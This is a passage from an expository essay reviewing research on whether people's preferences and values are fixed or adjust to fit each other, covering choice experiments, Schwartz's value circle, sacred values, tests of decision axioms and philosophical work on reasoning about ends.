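*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) used job offers to test whether people's wants shift as well as their beliefs. Eighty students rated how desirable and how important various features of a job were, then imagined offers from two department store chains.

| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
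| Office | private | cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Vacation | minimal | better |

For half the students, Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best was in a dull industrial area. For the rest, the locations were swapped. Location usually determined the choice. 92% chose Splendor when it had the good location, and 72% chose Bonnie's Best when it did.

The students also changed their ratings of the other features to favour the job they chose. For example, those who chose Splendor came to rate a short commute and a private office as more important than those who chose Bonnie's Best did, although the two groups' ratings had not differed reliably at first. The importance of salary did not change in this way. Someone who simply weighed the features would not need to change any of these ratings. They could accept Splendor for its location while still disliking its short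 vacation.

Fixed wants could explain some of the change, since a long commute may bother people less if it takes them somewhere lively. A second experiment with 80 other students therefore left out the locations. These students were told to wait before choosing, because another company might buy one of the chains and eliminate its new jobs. While waiting, they rated the features again, and only then said which job they leaned towards. This order avoids the problem in the libel experiment, where students said which way they leaned first.

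The table shows the combined desirability scores, excluding four students who changed their choice. Positive scores favour Splendor, and each rating could range from −1 to 1.

| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |

Students who chose Bonnie's Best had already shifted their preferences before they committed to a choice, but those who chose Splendor had barely done so. Even the final shift in desirability among those who chose Splendor was not significant. The two groups also differed before they saw the offers, so existing preferences account for part of the choice.

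These shifts were smaller than those in the libel case. Simon and colleagues suggest this is partly because the legal questions were more ambiguous. Nobody is likely to decide that a lower salary is better than a higher one, but people could reasonably see the internet as more like a newspaper or more like a telephone system. The shifts may also be temporary. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon and colleagues reported that shifts in preferences for job features faded soon after the choice. Such shifts may therefore help people decide without changing what they value in the long run.

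### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have studied changes after a choice for longer. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, such as a toaster, and let them choose one of two to keep. When they rated the goods again, they tended to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people do this to reduce discomfort. The rejected item's good points conflict with the decision to reject it, so the chooser comes to think less of them.

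Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved in 2010 that Brehm's method can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. They assumed only that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and that people's choices partly reflect what they prefer.

Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a radio at 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise. Her true liking is 6 for one and 4 for the other, and she chooses the one she truly prefers 80% of the time. She then rates both again, and these second ratings are right on average. When she chooses correctly, the chosen item's rating rises by 1 on average and the rejected item's falls by 1, a spread of 2. When she chooses wrongly, the spread is −2. The average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so choosing an item appears to have made her like it more, although her liking for both items stayed the same.

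Chen and Risen also asked people to rate items twice before choosing between them. The ratings still spread apart in favor of the items people later chose, though the choice can't have caused this because it came afterward. Researchers can use the spread in such a group as a baseline and look for a larger spread among people who choose after the first rating but before the second.

A meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined more than 40 studies that controlled for the problem. It found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In another test, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to choose between holiday destinations they couldn't see. People then gave a higher rating to the destination they had supposedly chosen, but not if a computer had made the choice. A blind choice can't reveal an existing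 preference, so Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply.

Their objection also applies less to the libel and job studies, because the researchers did not pick options that people had at first rated about equally. The average gap between Quest's supporters and Smith's grew fivefold after the verdict, when it should have stayed the same if opinions were fixed and errors in the ratings were random.

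### Writing against one's own opinion

Dissonance theory also predicts that people who choose to argue for something they oppose will come to oppose it less. People who have no choice can attribute their behaviour to the instructions, so their views should change less.

David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told they could refuse, others wrote one with little choice, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the first two groups. But people in the first group ended up more favourable to the position they had defended than people who wrote about the neutral topic.

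So the study did not reproduce the effect of free choice, which is the hardest part to explain without dissonance. Thinking of arguments for a position may persuade a writer whether or not they chose to write the essay. A person who derived every opinion from reasons would also change their mind after finding new reasons. The failed replication doesn't undermine the controlled studies of choice, which used a different method, but it makes discomfort a less convincing explanation for their results.

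### Explanations that keep the premises fixed

A student might have judged the arguments in the libel case one at a time. If Quest's first argument convinced her, she could have treated it as evidence when judging the next. This would bring her opinions on related facts into line without changing a premise, as with Smith's record and the company rule. But a leaning towards Quest is not evidence that the internet resembles a newspaper. If the leaning changes her opinion of that comparison, her conclusion has influenced a premise, even if she considers only one premise at a time. Because the experiments collected ratings at only two or three moments, we can't tell whether opinions changed one at a time in this way or all adjusted together in a network.

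She might also have searched for evidence unevenly. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept an argument uncritically if they agree with its conclusion and check it more carefully if they don't. Every student in the libel case read the same arguments for both sides, but a student who leaned towards Quest might have thought of more ways in which the internet is like a newspaper. Her opinion would then follow from the evidence she had considered, as the axioms-plus-consequences picture requires. A defender of that picture would still have to explain why her search favoured the conclusion she already preferred.

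Wishful thinking could explain why people praised the job they were about to accept. Harman points out that wanting something to happen can be a reason to make it happen, but not to believe that it has happened. Yudkowsky's decision system follows this rule, because its utilities don't affect its probabilities. A wishful thinker breaks the rule, so their beliefs don't follow from their evidence alone. Wishful thinking explains the libel case less well, because the students had nothing to gain from either verdict. They may have wanted to feel sure of their decision, but either verdict could have satisfied that wish.

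A network with links in both directions can shift beliefs to fit a conclusion without any wish for that conclusion. In Holyoak and Simon's simulation, a slight initial disagreement with regulating the internet grew into a firm verdict for Smith and acceptance of all his arguments. But Holyoak and Simon set the links and their strengths themselves, so the simulation shows only that such a network could produce the students' answers. *The dynamics of bidirectional thought* also uses a two-way network to explain these shifts, along with the effect of anchors on judgments.

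Only one of ten early questions in the first experiment predicted the students' verdicts, the one about whether the law should regulate communication on the internet. Students who later sided with Quest averaged 1.96 on this question, and those who later sided with Smith averaged −1.09. A model with fixed premises can therefore explain why the students reached different verdicts. It has more difficulty explaining why they then disagreed about newspapers and telephones, since their opinions on those had been similar at the start.

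Defenders of fixed wants can reply that a short commute and a private office, two features of the job offers, are means to other things. A student thinking about the offers might realise that a long commute would leave her no time for friends, and so rate commuting time as more important without changing what she basically wants. But that discovery gives her no reason to care less about salary or vacation, so it doesn't explain why preferences for the different features fitted together much better after the choice than before it in the first job experiment. The reply also fails for the blind choices, because people learned nothing about the destinations by choosing.

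But a taste for private offices or a particular holiday destination is hardly a basic want. A student could revise all her ratings of the two jobs while her concern for her family and her own happiness stayed the same. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people adjust some opinions and preferences to fit a decision, but they don't show that people adjust their terminal values. To test that, researchers would have to measure those values well before an important decision, and again long enough afterwards for any temporary shift to fade.

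## Regularities in what people value

People can stop wanting private offices without changing their basic desires. Personal values, the broad and lasting priorities that psychologists measure with questionnaires, are much closer than such tastes to what matters most to people. Researchers have measured these values in many countries, and sometimes in the same people months or years apart, so they can look for patterns in them.

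If people's basic wants were separate axioms, any mixture of them could occur. The preference axioms allow a person to give the greatest weight to both power and kindness. A constraint on value structure would limit which priorities occur together. Suppose 20% of people have power among their top priorities and 20% have helping others. If the two were unrelated, 4% of people would have both. A figure of 1% would suggest a constraint, but local custom or the wording of one survey could also explain it. A real constraint should appear in many countries and with different questionnaires. It should also affect how a person's priorities change, so that when one rises, another tends to fall.

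### Rokeach's two lists

In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values in two lists. His 18 terminal values were states of affairs, such as salvation and a world at peace. His 18 instrumental values were ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. Rokeach's use of "instrumental" differs from the usual one, because someone can want to be honest for its own sake.

Rokeach had no theory of which values to include. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994) in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Rokeach collected candidates from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then kept those that overlapped least. Schwartz tested whether people's answers reflect Rokeach's distinction, using a survey with 30 values phrased as nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and 26 phrased as adjectives.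 If people treated the two as different kinds of value, their ratings of the nouns should have clustered together, and so should their ratings of the adjectives. Schwartz found no sign of this. He also cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both ways, and the phrasing made almost no difference.

This is evidence against Rokeach's classification, but it doesn't show that people fail to separate ends from means. A shopkeeper who is honest only because cheats lose customers may rate honesty as very important, whether the survey lists it as "honest" or "honesty". To find out whether he values honesty for its own sake, a researcher would have to ask what he would do if cheating were safe. Rokeach recognised that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another.

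### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz replaced the two lists with ten broad values, which he derived from three things every society has to deal with: people's bodily needs, their dealings with one another, and the survival of groups. In his theory the values form a circle. The table lists them in order around the circle, so the last is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
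| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
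| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, with tradition further from the centre.

Values next to each other are compatible because a single action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other. For example, someone who works hard for personal success has less time for people who need help. If a boss asks an employee to do something she objects to, complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction.

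Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most were schoolteachers or university students. Respondents rated each of 56 values, such as wealth or forgiveness, as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

A computer program then turned the correlations between ratings into distances on a flat map. Suppose that ratings of "helpful" and "honest" correlate at 0.5, "honest" and "wealth" at −0.2, and "helpful" and "wealth" at −0.3. The program puts "helpful" and "honest" closest together, and "helpful" and "wealth" furthest apart. Only the order of the distances has to match the order of the correlations. The 56 values form 1,540 pairs, too many for a flat map to match perfectly, so the program finds the best approximation.

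Schwartz then looked for lines that would divide the points into wedges, one for each broad value. He accepted a wedge if he had assigned at least 70% of the specific values in it to that broad value beforehand. All ten broad values had separate wedges in only 29% of samples, but in 84% each had its own wedge or shared one with a neighbour. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94.

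Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn each sample's circular order of ten values into the predicted one. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7 swaps. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, ignoring rotations and mirror images, and all but one of the samples were closer to the predicted order than chance would explain. The fit was better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America.

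### Nineteen values in 49 groups

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. It split universalism, for example, into tolerance, concern for all people and care for nature, and added humility and "face", which means protecting one's public image. The largest test, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), included 53,472 people and 32 language versions. Participants read 57 short descriptions of what matters to someone of their own gender and said how much that person was like them, instead of rating abstract words.

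The 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order when all groups were weighted equally. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the overall map on two dimensions. All 49 groups matched it on the first, and 40 did on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second.

Some of the narrower values were hard to measure. Each had three questions, and the answers to those about humility agreed well enough in only 4 of the 49 groups. People in about half the groups also didn't clearly separate achievement, control over others and control over resources. People in more developed countries separated these three values more clearly. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that the differences between kinds of self-interest may matter less where life is harder.

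The groups also had similar priorities. In a typical group, people rated the two kinds of benevolence highest, followed by self-direction, and the two kinds of power lowest. Most of the groups were convenience samples, and people may exaggerate how much they care about others. Even so, the agreement is some evidence that people share basic values, perhaps because people everywhere have similar needs. It doesn't show that each person derives their other wants from those values.

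*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently in a sample of 9,590 Chinese people aged 11 to 60.

The change from ten values to 19 divided the same circle of values more finely. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, which one can divide into a few broad colours or many narrow ones. Researchers have used as few as two values and as many as 19. Goetz similarly argued that nothing in a set of statements determines which of them are axioms. Researchers' ability to measure 19 values therefore doesn't mean that people have 19 basic wants.

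### Questions chosen by researchers

Researchers can find a pattern only among the values they ask about. Schwartz therefore invited his collaborators to add values from their own cultures, which they did for 19 samples. Almost all the added values fell where the theory would put them. Chastity, for example, fell within tradition. Schwartz also looked for large empty areas on the maps, which might mean the survey had missed some values, and found none.

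The second check would not detect a missing value that was unrelated to both main oppositions, because such a value would belong near the centre of the map and leaving it out would not create a gap around the edge. Some of the values Schwartz included did not consistently fall in the same region. "Healthy" fell within security in 57% of samples, and "self-respect" fell within achievement in 36%. Schwartz had also considered spirituality as an eleventh broad value, but it formed its own region in 42% of samples.

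*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) tested Schwartz's 19 values alongside a rival theory's 18. The rival values fall into six groups and include social support, religiosity and belonging. Two different lists can both predict how people behave, so a list that predicts behaviour need not contain the values from which people derive their others.

All of these questionnaires also depend on people's descriptions of themselves. A man may sincerely describe helpfulness as a guiding principle and rarely help anyone. Schwartz and Cieciuch let people choose from four answers saying that a description was like them and only two saying that it wasn't, because most people think it good to hold values. The extra positive answers allow finer distinctions but don't show whether an answer is true.

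### How two dispositions could produce the circle

The circle seems to support the coherentist picture, since each value appears to strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. But a map of correlations doesn't reveal what causes them. Suppose that each person has two fixed dispositions. One, a, is how much they care about other people compared with themselves, and the other, b, is how much they like novelty compared with safety. Each value has an angle θ on the circle, and a person's rating of it is

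rating = a cos θ + b sin θ

If a and b vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, the correlation between any two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours among ten evenly spaced values are 36 degrees apart, so they correlate at 0.81. Values at right angles have a correlation of 0, and opposites −1. Real ratings contain errors and other influences, so their correlations are weaker, but the program would still draw a circle. In this example, all ten values follow from two dispositions, much as theorems follow from axioms, and no value affects any other.

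Some of the opposition may also come from how researchers process the ratings. Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers often subtract each person's average from all their ratings. The adjusted ratings must then add up to zero, so if one is higher, others have to be lower. After this adjustment, ten unrelated values would look slightly opposed, with correlations of −1/9, or about −0.11. But the adjustment can't explain why stimulation is opposite security instead of next to it.

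The cross-cultural maps are therefore good evidence for a constraint on which priorities occur together, but they don't favour either explanation of how it arises. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to know what happens when one value changes.

### From differences between people to changes in one person

A pattern across people may not hold within any one person. Suppose Ann rates wealth 2 and helping others 6, Ben rates both 4, and Carl rates wealth 6 and helping 2. Across the three, people who value wealth more value helping less. If all three later raise both ratings by one point, that pattern stays the same, even though the two values have risen together in each person.

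Researchers can study individuals by placing each person on the same map as the values, closest to the values that person rates highest. Someone close to security should then rate conformity fairly high and stimulation, on the far side of the map, low. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann used two representative surveys and largely confirmed that individuals of different ages organise their values in this circle, although their priorities differ. But someone with two fixed dispositions would also have a profile like this.

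Changes in people's values over time are more informative than the ratings themselves. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) measured people's values twice in each of four studies and mapped the changes.

| People | Time between surveys | Variation in changes explained by two dimensions | Largest departure from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 high school students, Germany and nearby countries | 9 months | 36% | Two pairs of neighbours swapped |
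| 129 British university students | 1 year | 36% | Achievement near the centre |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | 33% | Stimulation near tradition and conformity |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 33% | Concern for society near security |

In each study, neighbouring values generally changed in the same direction and opposing values in opposite directions, but there were clear exceptions. For example, among the students surveyed three months apart, those whose rating of stimulation rose tended to lower their rating of hedonism, its neighbour. Two dimensions would explain at least a fifth of the variation even if the changes were unrelated, so 33% to 36% is fairly modest. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) cites a later study by Vecchione and colleagues that found the same general pattern.

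Bardi and colleagues suggest that people adjust because conflicting priorities cause them trouble. An employee who has come to care more about both obedience and independence will feel torn each time her boss makes an objectionable request. After enough of these conflicts, she may let one of the two values become less important. Goetz thinks something similar happens in a network of preferences.

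Measurement error could produce some of the pattern. If 70% of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences between them, and scores from the two surveys correlate at 0.65, the correlation between their real priorities is 0.65 / 0.70, or about 0.93. Most of the apparent change would be noise. Someone who feels adventurous on the day of the second survey may rate stimulation and self-direction a little higher and security a little lower, and her changes will fit the circle even though her lasting priorities are the same.

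Some of the change was probably real, however. The Australian adults who reported more upheaval since the first survey, such as a death in the family, changed their values more, with a correlation of 0.25. Even real changes can be temporary. Bardi and colleagues cite a study that compared different groups of people before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Security values were higher soon after the attacks but later returned to their earlier level.

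Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, looked for signs that conflict between values itself leads to change. They followed children and adolescents in seven cultures and measured how far each child's values departed from the usual pattern. A child who rated both security and stimulation highly, for example, would fit poorly. Poor fit came before change. The coherentist picture would predict this, but a child who ticked boxes at random would also fit poorly and then seem to change by the next survey.

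People don't always expect these trade-offs. Foad and colleagues asked 124 British students how important various values had been to them, were now and would be in the future. Those who rated self-transcendence and self-enhancement thought both had become more important to them and would continue to. This pattern did not hold for every value, since ratings of conservation did not rise steadily. In a later study, older people may have been more aware of the conflict. Perhaps people discover that two priorities conflict only when they have to choose between them.

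### Raising one value to see what happens to the others

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, changed people's values with a method of Rokeach's. In this method, people receive feedback that makes them dissatisfied with how much they care about a particular value, and they usually respond by giving it more importance. Maio and colleagues measured a wide range of values before and after the feedback, including many that the feedback did not cover.

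Raising the importance of one set of values also raised that of values serving similar motives and lowered that of values serving opposing ones. Values that served neither similar nor opposing motives stayed the same. For instance, the theory predicts that someone who comes to care more about equality will also care more about world peace, less about wealth, and the same amount about politeness.

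In the experiment, when one value became more important to people, its neighbours did too. People may think of importance as relative, so that raising one value automatically lowers the rest, but that would not explain this result. If ten values each had a 10% share of a person's concern and one rose to 19%, the other nine could each drop to 9%, so its neighbours would lose as much as its opposites.

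The two dispositions could still explain the result. If the feedback about equality increased a person's general concern for others, every value would shift as the circle predicts. But then feedback about one value would have changed the basic disposition that value supposedly derived from. In the axioms-plus-consequences picture, changing a consequence should not change the axioms. The experiment is therefore the best evidence in this research for mutual adjustment, although it doesn't show that the values influence one another directly.

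Four further experiments tested whether bringing a value to mind affects behaviour. Words related to achievement made people more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, while words related to benevolence did the reverse. Reminders of security made people cleaner and less curious, and reminders of self-direction had the opposite effect. These results deserve more caution, because other researchers have often failed to reproduce experiments of this type. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues twice failed to reproduce an earlier finding that achievement words improve performance. The first experiment didn't use this method, so these failures aren't direct evidence against it, but it still needs independent replication.

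### What twins can reveal about values

If people were born with their basic values, twin studies might show it. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Researchers can estimate heritability, the proportion of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences, by doubling the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If identical twins' ratings of a value correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.22, heritability is 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36. This assumes that identical twins' upbringings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their values.

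Twins who grew up apart avoid part of that problem. *Work Values* (Keller, Bouchard and colleagues, 1992) studied such twins and estimated that genes accounted for about 40% of the variation in what they wanted from a job. Waller and colleagues (1990), who studied twins raised together and apart, put the figure at about half for religious interests, attitudes and values.

These estimates can't identify anyone's basic wants. Heritability concerns differences between people, so a want that everyone had from birth to the same degree would have a heritability of zero. The innate drives for water and salt may be close to this. A derived want can also be highly heritable. A girl whose genes make her bold may come to value adventure because taking risks usually goes well for her, and her identical twin would probably learn the same lesson. Both pictures of the mind are therefore compatible with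 any level of heritability.

### Refusing to sell

Some people say they would never trade certain things for money, such as a child's life or holy land. Psychologists call these sacred or protected values. Unlike someone who can't compare two apartments, a person who refuses to sell holy land has a very firm preference.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, described a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. People condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, however, they thought better of him for taking his time. They seem to have objected to his even considering a price.

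Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about imaginary peace deals. Each deal required the person's own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding money to the deal made people who held the concession sacred angrier. But they were less angry if the other side also gave up something it held sacred, although this brought them no material benefit.

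This is evidence against a simple common scale on which a deal is worth the sum of its parts, because on that scale adding money should never make a deal worse. A utility function over complete outcomes can still represent these people's preferences, because "peace with a concession" and "peace with a concession we sold" can count as different outcomes. The example of the traveller who didn't want to be a coward can be handled the same way. This keeps the single scale, but the scale then has to include what a payment means to the person as well as what the money can buy.

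Many refusals to trade a value are also less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) asked people who said they would never trade a certain value to think of cases where they might. Many then found exceptions. People were also more willing to accept harm to a protected value when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit. If the value had unlimited priority, even a tiny risk to it would outweigh any other gain. Their later answers therefore fit the continuity axiom better than their first statements did.

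Sacred values therefore do not have to be axioms. Someone may call a value absolute because they have never considered a hard case, or to show loyalty to their group. The settlers and Palestinians who became less angry when the other side made a sacrifice still cared about their land or their right of return, but they objected more to being paid to give it up than to giving it up.

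## What reflection does to a person's values

When Baron and Leshner asked people to think about hard cases, many found exceptions to values they had called absolute. So the axioms-plus-consequences picture might describe how people's wants would be arranged after enough thought, even if it doesn't describe how they are arranged now. Leonard Savage broke the independence axiom when he first answered Allais's questions. Once he saw the conflict, he changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he had more reason than most people to side with the axiom, since his own theory includes a form of it.

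### Do people side with the axioms?

In the 1960s some decision theorists expected reasonable people to follow the axioms once someone had explained them properly. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974) by giving people arguments for the independence axiom. The arguments persuaded few of those who had broken it. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse recently found the same in two much larger studies.

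Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to the axioms by asking about the rules first. They showed 110 people, mostly students, rules in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C automatically gets A instead of C. For each rule, people decided whether to let it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves, and this decision could affect their pay.

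People in experiments often do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C rather than A to someone who picks A over B and B over C. On average, about 85% of people accepted each of the six axioms, and about 10% accepted its opposite.

Accepting an axiom didn't make people more likely to obey it. They then chose between lotteries of a kind that had led to violations in earlier studies. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

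The researchers then showed people each rule they had accepted next to their choices that broke it. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was. The table includes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. The person comparing three apartments by their ranks violated this axiom.

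| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People changed their choices to fit the axioms much more often than to fit their opposites, so a wish to please the experimenter can't explain the whole result. But in a fifth of the conflicts with an opposite, they changed their choices to obey a rule that makes little sense, so some people will apparently follow any rule they have already accepted. Tiredness may explain why people left some conflicts unresolved. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

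The evidence for independence is weaker still. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the study online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. The participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the higher scorers to side with it more often.

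Bayle and his co-authors reanalysed the laboratory data, adjusting for some people contributing many more conflicts than others. They found a reliable difference between an axiom and its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. In their own online experiment with 451 people, those who broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. However, 51% had accepted the opposite beforehand, which suggests that many hadn't understood the rules.

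Bayle and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that people who violate independence are rejecting it. Only 29 laboratory conflicts involved the opposite of independence, too few to detect a modest difference, and people who broke independence were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may not see how a rule about mixtures of lotteries applies to their choices, in which case violating the axiom would not mean rejecting it.

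The order of the steps may explain part of the disagreement with Slovic and Tversky. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that critics think Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may overstate the appeal of the axioms. The coloured circles hide whatever might make a violation attractive. Someone who accepts independence for circles has not yet considered turning down a guaranteed fortune, and when she does, she may stick to the rule because she has already committed to it. Slovic and Tversky's subjects, by contrast, considered arguments about gambles they could see. Researchers could test this by asking half of a group to judge the rules first and the other half to judge the gambles first.

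Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students about imaginary retirement investments, showed them where their answers broke the axioms, and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers fit almost all of the axioms better. So people often become more consistent when they see a conflict, though for the independence axiom it is unclear how much of the change comes from agreeing with the axiom.

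One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the choices breaking the rule were the ones that "troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched them all to follow the rule. This person may not have been correcting a mistake, because someone with no settled preference between two gambles can use an axiom to form one, much as Ariely's subjects based a price on the last one they had given.

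### Can people reason about ends?

Someone can revise every choice to fit the preference axioms and still want the same things as before. An older dispute is about whether reasoning can also change what people basically want. Hume held that reason serves the passions and cannot criticise them. On his view, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger is not making a mistake in reasoning, unless his preference depends on a false belief. If Hume is right, reflection can improve the desires a person derives from more basic ones (their theorems), but it cannot give them a reason to change the basic desires themselves (their axioms).

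The philosopher Henry Richardson argues against this in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He points out that many ends are too vague to act on, so people have to specify them. Suppose a surgeon wants to be both a good mother and a good doctor, and the two conflict most evenings. She can't yet look for the best means, because "being a good mother" doesn't settle whether she has to be home for supper. She may decide that it requires her to be there whenever her children are ill or in trouble, but not every evening. This is a more exact version of her end rather than a means to it, and she can judge it by how well it fits her other ends.

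David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends* (1994), explains how someone could have a reason to adopt a new end. A student may want to settle on a career, which she can do only by coming to care about a particular one. If she settles on medicine, she will want to practise it for its own sake, even though she took it up to have a career to care about. She acquires this terminal value on purpose, unlike Mill's miser, who came to love money without deciding to. Schmidtz calls goals like settling on a career "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve them by acquiring other goals.

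In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person's desires can justify one another. Suppose a man wants to help a sick neighbour, a bereaved colleague and a cousin who has lost his job. If he also wanted to help people in trouble generally, that desire would explain the other three, and they would be evidence that it suits him. Smith thinks the more unified set of desires is more rational, and that a person may have to give up a desire that fits badly with the rest. He compares this to what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the result of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree.

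A Humean can accept all three examples and explain each by a further desire. The surgeon wants to keep both her roles, the student wants a career, and the man wants his concerns to make sense together. On this view, someone who didn't care whether his desires were unified would have no reason to unify them. The best counterexample to the Humean view comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes. Parfit thinks this man's desires are irrational in themselves, even though he has made no mistake about facts or means.

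Sharon Street replies that he seems irrational mainly because we imagine an ordinary person with one strange gap in what he cares about. If he really didn't care about Tuesdays, and planned his dentist's appointments accordingly, he would be very unlike us, but it is hard to say what he had got wrong. Few people share his attitude, so our reaction to it is a poor guide to whether it is irrational. This is a reasonable defence of Hume, but it gives little support to the axioms-plus-consequences picture, which requires the surgeon's earlier desires to imply the result of her reasoning. Wanting to keep both roles doesn't imply that she must be home for illness but not for supper, and another surgeon with the same desires could have specified them differently. Hume could be right that all reasoning about ends starts from some desire, even if no fixed set of desires implies the rest.

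### Value systematization

The general desire to help people in trouble came after the particular ones. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process in which such a latecomer takes over. A person learns to see their earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo compares this to physicists' discovery that Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. He is mainly interested in how the values of AI systems might change, but most of his clear examples are human:

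- A person who cares about those around them comes to care about a far wider circle.
- Someone who dislikes several ways in which people harm nature comes to think of themselves as an environmentalist.
- A child who wants to win games grows into an adult who wants large achievements.
- A person with ordinary moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare.

The last example is the only one in which a single value is supposed to cover nearly everything, and Ngo thinks it appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about keeping their existing values. He calls the wish to keep them conservatism. Suppose a woman holds ten firm moral judgements. Three principles account for all ten, while the single principle "reduce suffering" accounts for eight. If she adopts the single principle, she will have two fewer principles but must give up two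 judgements. She will do it if an extra principle bothers her more than giving up a judgement does.

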